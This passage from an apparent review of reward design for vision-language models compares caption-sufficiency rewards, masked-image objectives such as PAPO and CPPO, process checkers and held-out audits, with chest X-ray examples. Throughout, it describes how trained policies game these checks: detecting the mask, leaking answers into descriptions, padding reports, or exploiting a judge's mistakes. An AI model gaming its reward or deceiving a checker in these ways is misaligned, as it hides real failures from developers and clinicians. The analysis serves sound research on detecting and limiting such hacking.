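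For the first 40 training steps, the Solver works without the image so that it learns to rely on the captions, and after that it receives both. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks reached 49.6%, compared with 47.4% for DAPO, the ordinary algorithm whose settings are closest to PRCO's. Removing the leak detector lowered accuracy to 48.7%, so leaked answers did some harm, but most of the gain remained without the detector. Withholding the image from the Solver throughout lowered accuracy to 47.7%.

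Once the Solver has the image, it can succeed despite a poor caption. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this and also that the reward doesn't verify every visual statement. They had GPT-5.5 look at the images and rate captions for 200 questions. When two captions for the same question differed, the reward agreed with GPT-5.5 about which was better 73.5% of the time, which is reasonable but still means that about one comparison in four went the wrong way.

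### Making the output change when the image is masked

Another family of methods compares the policy's output with and without most of the image. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* introduced the best-known one, PAPO. After the policy writes an answer, PAPO hides a random 60% of the image and recomputes the probability of the same tokens. The training objective is

GRPO objective + γ × KL(policy with the full image ‖ policy with the masked image),

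where γ sets the strength of the new term. The policy gains when hiding the image changes its output, as with the cropped images in mDPO.

This term measures only how much the answer depends on the image. Suppose half of the films show an effusion, and three policies each give "effusion" a probability of 0.5 when most of the film is masked.

| Policy | P("effusion") on a sick patient | P("effusion") on a healthy patient | KL term | Accuracy |
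|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the film | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 90% |
| Reads it backward | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 10% |
| Says "no" to any unmasked film | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 50% |

The third policy is the easiest way to satisfy the check, because it only has to detect whether the film is intact. All three policies get the same bonus, so they differ only in the reward they get for correct answers.

The form of the term used in training makes this worse. If r is a token's probability with the full image divided by its probability with the masked one, the term is r − log r − 1. This is 6.7 when r is 10 and 1.4 when r is 0.1, so the policy gains even from tokens that the full image makes less likely.

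The KL term has no upper limit, so a policy can keep raising it after it has stopped solving problems. With γ at 0.02, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9% across the benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for GRPO. With γ at 0.04, training collapsed and the average fell to 34.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at 0.02 and began filling its reasoning with unrelated words. Masking the whole image made collapse more likely, which the paper attributes to a black image encouraging attention to the image "regardless of its content".

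The remedy penalizes randomness in the output with both the full and the masked image. This prevented collapse in the 7-billion-parameter model at 0.02, but not in the smaller model at 0.04. It also limits a simple exploit in which a policy produces near-random text whenever the image is masked.

With this remedy, PAPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 58.8% to 61.7% overall, and from 54.1% to 59.4% on the four benchmarks that depend most on the image. About three quarters of the second gain came from one synthetic counting test. The largest gain in the paper, from 55.0% to 63.2%, is mostly due to the baseline collapsing during training, since the baseline scored 62.3% when it also had a penalty on randomness. In another comparison, with neither method using a KL penalty toward the starting model, PAPO led by only 0.2 points at 7B but by 3.0 points at 3B.

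### Successors to the masking objective

Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *CPPO*, criticize PAPO for its unlimited KL term and for reinforcing wrong perceptions along with right ones. Their method compares the full image with two altered versions. One has light changes, such as noise or a small rotation, that shouldn't affect the answer. The other has 80% of its patches masked or keeps only 30% of the picture. If D₁ and D₂ are the KL divergences between the policy's output on the full image and on the lightly and heavily altered versions, the loss for a token is

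loss = −log(e^(−D₁/τ) / (e^(−D₁/τ) + e^(−D₂/τ))),

where τ is a constant. When D₁ is zero, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13 as D₂/τ rises from 0 to 2, and a further rise to 5 can gain only another 0.12. A policy therefore has little to gain from extreme differences.

CPPO also applies the loss only to answers that score above their group's average, and only to the half of their tokens that become most uncertain when the image is masked. The policy that reads films backward would no longer get a bonus for its wrong answers. But a right answer can still be based on a false observation, and a policy could still pass the check by detecting that the image is masked.

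When Rezaei and colleagues doubled the loss weight from its best value, average accuracy fell from 38.6% to 35.2%, still slightly above GRPO's 34.7%. PAPO's average accuracy collapsed when its loss weight was doubled, but that test used different training data. CPPO takes 39% more training time than GRPO, but GRPO trained for twice as long still scored a point lower than CPPO.

Other work changes which tokens or images the comparison uses. *PRPO* (2026) argues that PAPO's equal treatment of all tokens obscures the few that carry visual information, and adjusts each token's advantage separately. *VC-OPD* (2026) uses comparisons between altered images in distillation, where a model learns from another model's judgments of its output. *Q-Hawkeye* (2026), which trains models to rate image quality, replaced masked images with degraded ones and got consistently better results. Blurring a photo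 changes the property the model has to judge. The equivalent for an X-ray would be to remove the effusion and leave the rest of the image unchanged, which is much harder than masking random patches.

### Do the gains hold up in other groups' tests?

Three of these studies compared their own method with GRPO, PAPO and Vision-SR1, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The benchmarks differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

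| Average accuracy | PEARL's study | PRCO's study | CPPO's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| Vision-SR1 | 42.1% | 44.9% | 43.9% |
| PAPO, built on GRPO | 45.8% | 44.7% | 46.8% |
| The study's own method | 47.9% | 49.6% | 48.2% |

Each of the three studies reported the best results for its own method. PAPO clearly beat GRPO in one study, tied with it in another and lost to it in the third. Vision-SR1 lost to GRPO in all three, but it was trained on different data, so these comparisons aren't a fair test of its reward. These results are a reason to discount the gains of PEARL, PRCO and CPPO until other groups have also tested them.

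Accuracy is also an indirect measure of grounding, since models trained on blank images can gain nearly as much accuracy as models trained on real ones. Counts of perception errors are more relevant. The PAPO researchers sorted errors by hand and found 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO than with GRPO. Miao and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to sort errors on one mathematics benchmark and found that PRCO reduced perception errors by 39.2%, compared with 7.6% for GRPO. None of these figures comes from medical images.

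### Combining dependence, sufficiency and truth

A description can contain enough information to answer a question and still be partly false, so some methods check both sufficiency and accuracy. *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding* (2025) has a model list the events in a video, with a time span for each. One reward depends on whether a second model can reach the same answer from the list alone. Another depends on whether the matching clip supports each event. A list with a false event that leads to the right answer earns the first reward but should lose the second.

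*VCap* (2026) gives a judge model both the image and a reference caption. The judge uses the reference to find possible omissions and contradictions, then checks each one against the image, which takes precedence if the two disagree. In the rib fracture example, a report that mentioned a fracture the reference denied would not be penalized if the judge could see the fracture. This solves the main problem with references if the judge reads the image correctly. *CCCaption* (2026) rewards completeness and correctness separately, which should help against both padding and the short, cautious captions that a reward for correctness alone can produce.

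*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a policy with a checker called PERCEVAL, which finds invented details in the policy's reasoning and lowers the advantage of those tokens. During training, the rate of invented details that PERCEVAL detected fell and then leveled off. The paper treats this as evidence against reward hacking, because a policy that was deceiving the checker would have kept lowering the rate. But the detected rate alone can't show whether the policy is deceiving PERCEVAL, since the rate could also level off after the policy learned a trick that works on some images, and it might keep falling if the policy was truly improving.

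### Keeping some checks out of training

A check gives much weaker evidence when it is also a reward, because training raises the score whether or not the model sees any better. Developers may therefore want to keep some checks as audits, which measure a model but never reward it. Audits can expose failures that don't show up in the reward. Li and colleagues used Gemini as an outside judge and found almost no change in shortcuts at the 7B scale, although the training reward was meant to reduce them. Gundersen and colleagues kept GREEN out of training, and it helped expose the failure of their RadGraph-F1 reward.

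Dependence tests, which swap or edit images, are good candidates for audits because they can show that a model ignores the image. But rewarding any change in the output reinforces wrong changes as well as right ones. Questions whose answers people have checked against the image are more useful in training, since the policy usually has to use the image to answer them correctly.

The main drawback of reserving a check for an audit is losing its training signal. In PEARL, the average was 3.1 points higher with the checklist reward than without it, so saving the checklist for an audit would have left developers with a worse model. Annotated films are also hard to spare when there are few of them, and radiologists' time is even harder to spare.

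An audit also becomes less reliable when developers use it to select models. Suppose they train 20 equally good models and keep the one with the best audit score. If random error in the audit has a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will appear about 3.7 points better than it is, on average. Hein and colleagues saw a version of this when they used GREEN to choose their training settings and ended up with long, repetitive reports.

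An audit must also have different weaknesses from the reward. GREEN is a limited audit of a RadCliQ reward because both rely on the same reference reports. An audit by a vision-language model similar to the training judge may share the judge's blind spots. Splitting a checklist between the reward and the audit by topic would help more than splitting it at random. If developers reward correct answers about fluid and audit answers about fractures, a gain on both would suggest that the model reads X-rays better, while a gain on fluid alone might come from learning how often each answer is correct.

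The table summarizes what each check verifies and how a policy could still get around it.

| Check | What it verifies | Remaining exploit | Evidence under training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box overlap (Gundersen and colleagues) | Truth about location | Draw boxes in average positions | Better boxes on four test sets; no test of its effect on reports |
| Boxes that gate findings (Musinguzi and colleagues) | Location of the region, and agreement with the reference | Average boxes with typical findings | Better report metrics than RadVLM, but close to a model trained without boxes |
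| Checklist and gate (Zhang and colleagues) | Truth of selected details | Guess the answers, especially to yes/no questions | 3.7 points above GRPO, partly from other changes |
| Answering from a description (Li and colleagues) | Whether the description is sufficient | Put the answer in the description | Small accuracy gains; shortcuts nearly unchanged at 7B |
| The same, with a leak detector (Miao and colleagues) | Sufficiency without an obvious leak | False details that still lead to the right answer | 2.2 points above DAPO; fewer perception errors |
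| Masked-image objective (*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*) | Dependence on the image | Notice the mask and change the output | Mixed results in other groups' tests; collapse when too strong |
| Contrast with light and heavy changes (Rezaei and colleagues) | Dependence, mainly in correct answers | Notice the mask, or be right for the wrong reason | 1.5 points above GRPO in its own study |
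| Keyword list (Yao and colleagues) | Mention of listed objects | Name objects without describing them correctly | Slightly more hacking than with reference words alone |
| Judge with the image (Yao and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues) | Truth, as the judge sees it | Exploit the judge's mistakes or say less | Gains on charts; mixed results elsewhere |
| Image-belief score (RadRef) | Agreement with another model's reading | Copy that model's errors | No published training run |
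| Reference metric (Gundersen and colleagues; Hein and colleagues) | Agreement with the written report | Typical findings, padding or very short reports | Higher scores, with severe hacking under some metrics |
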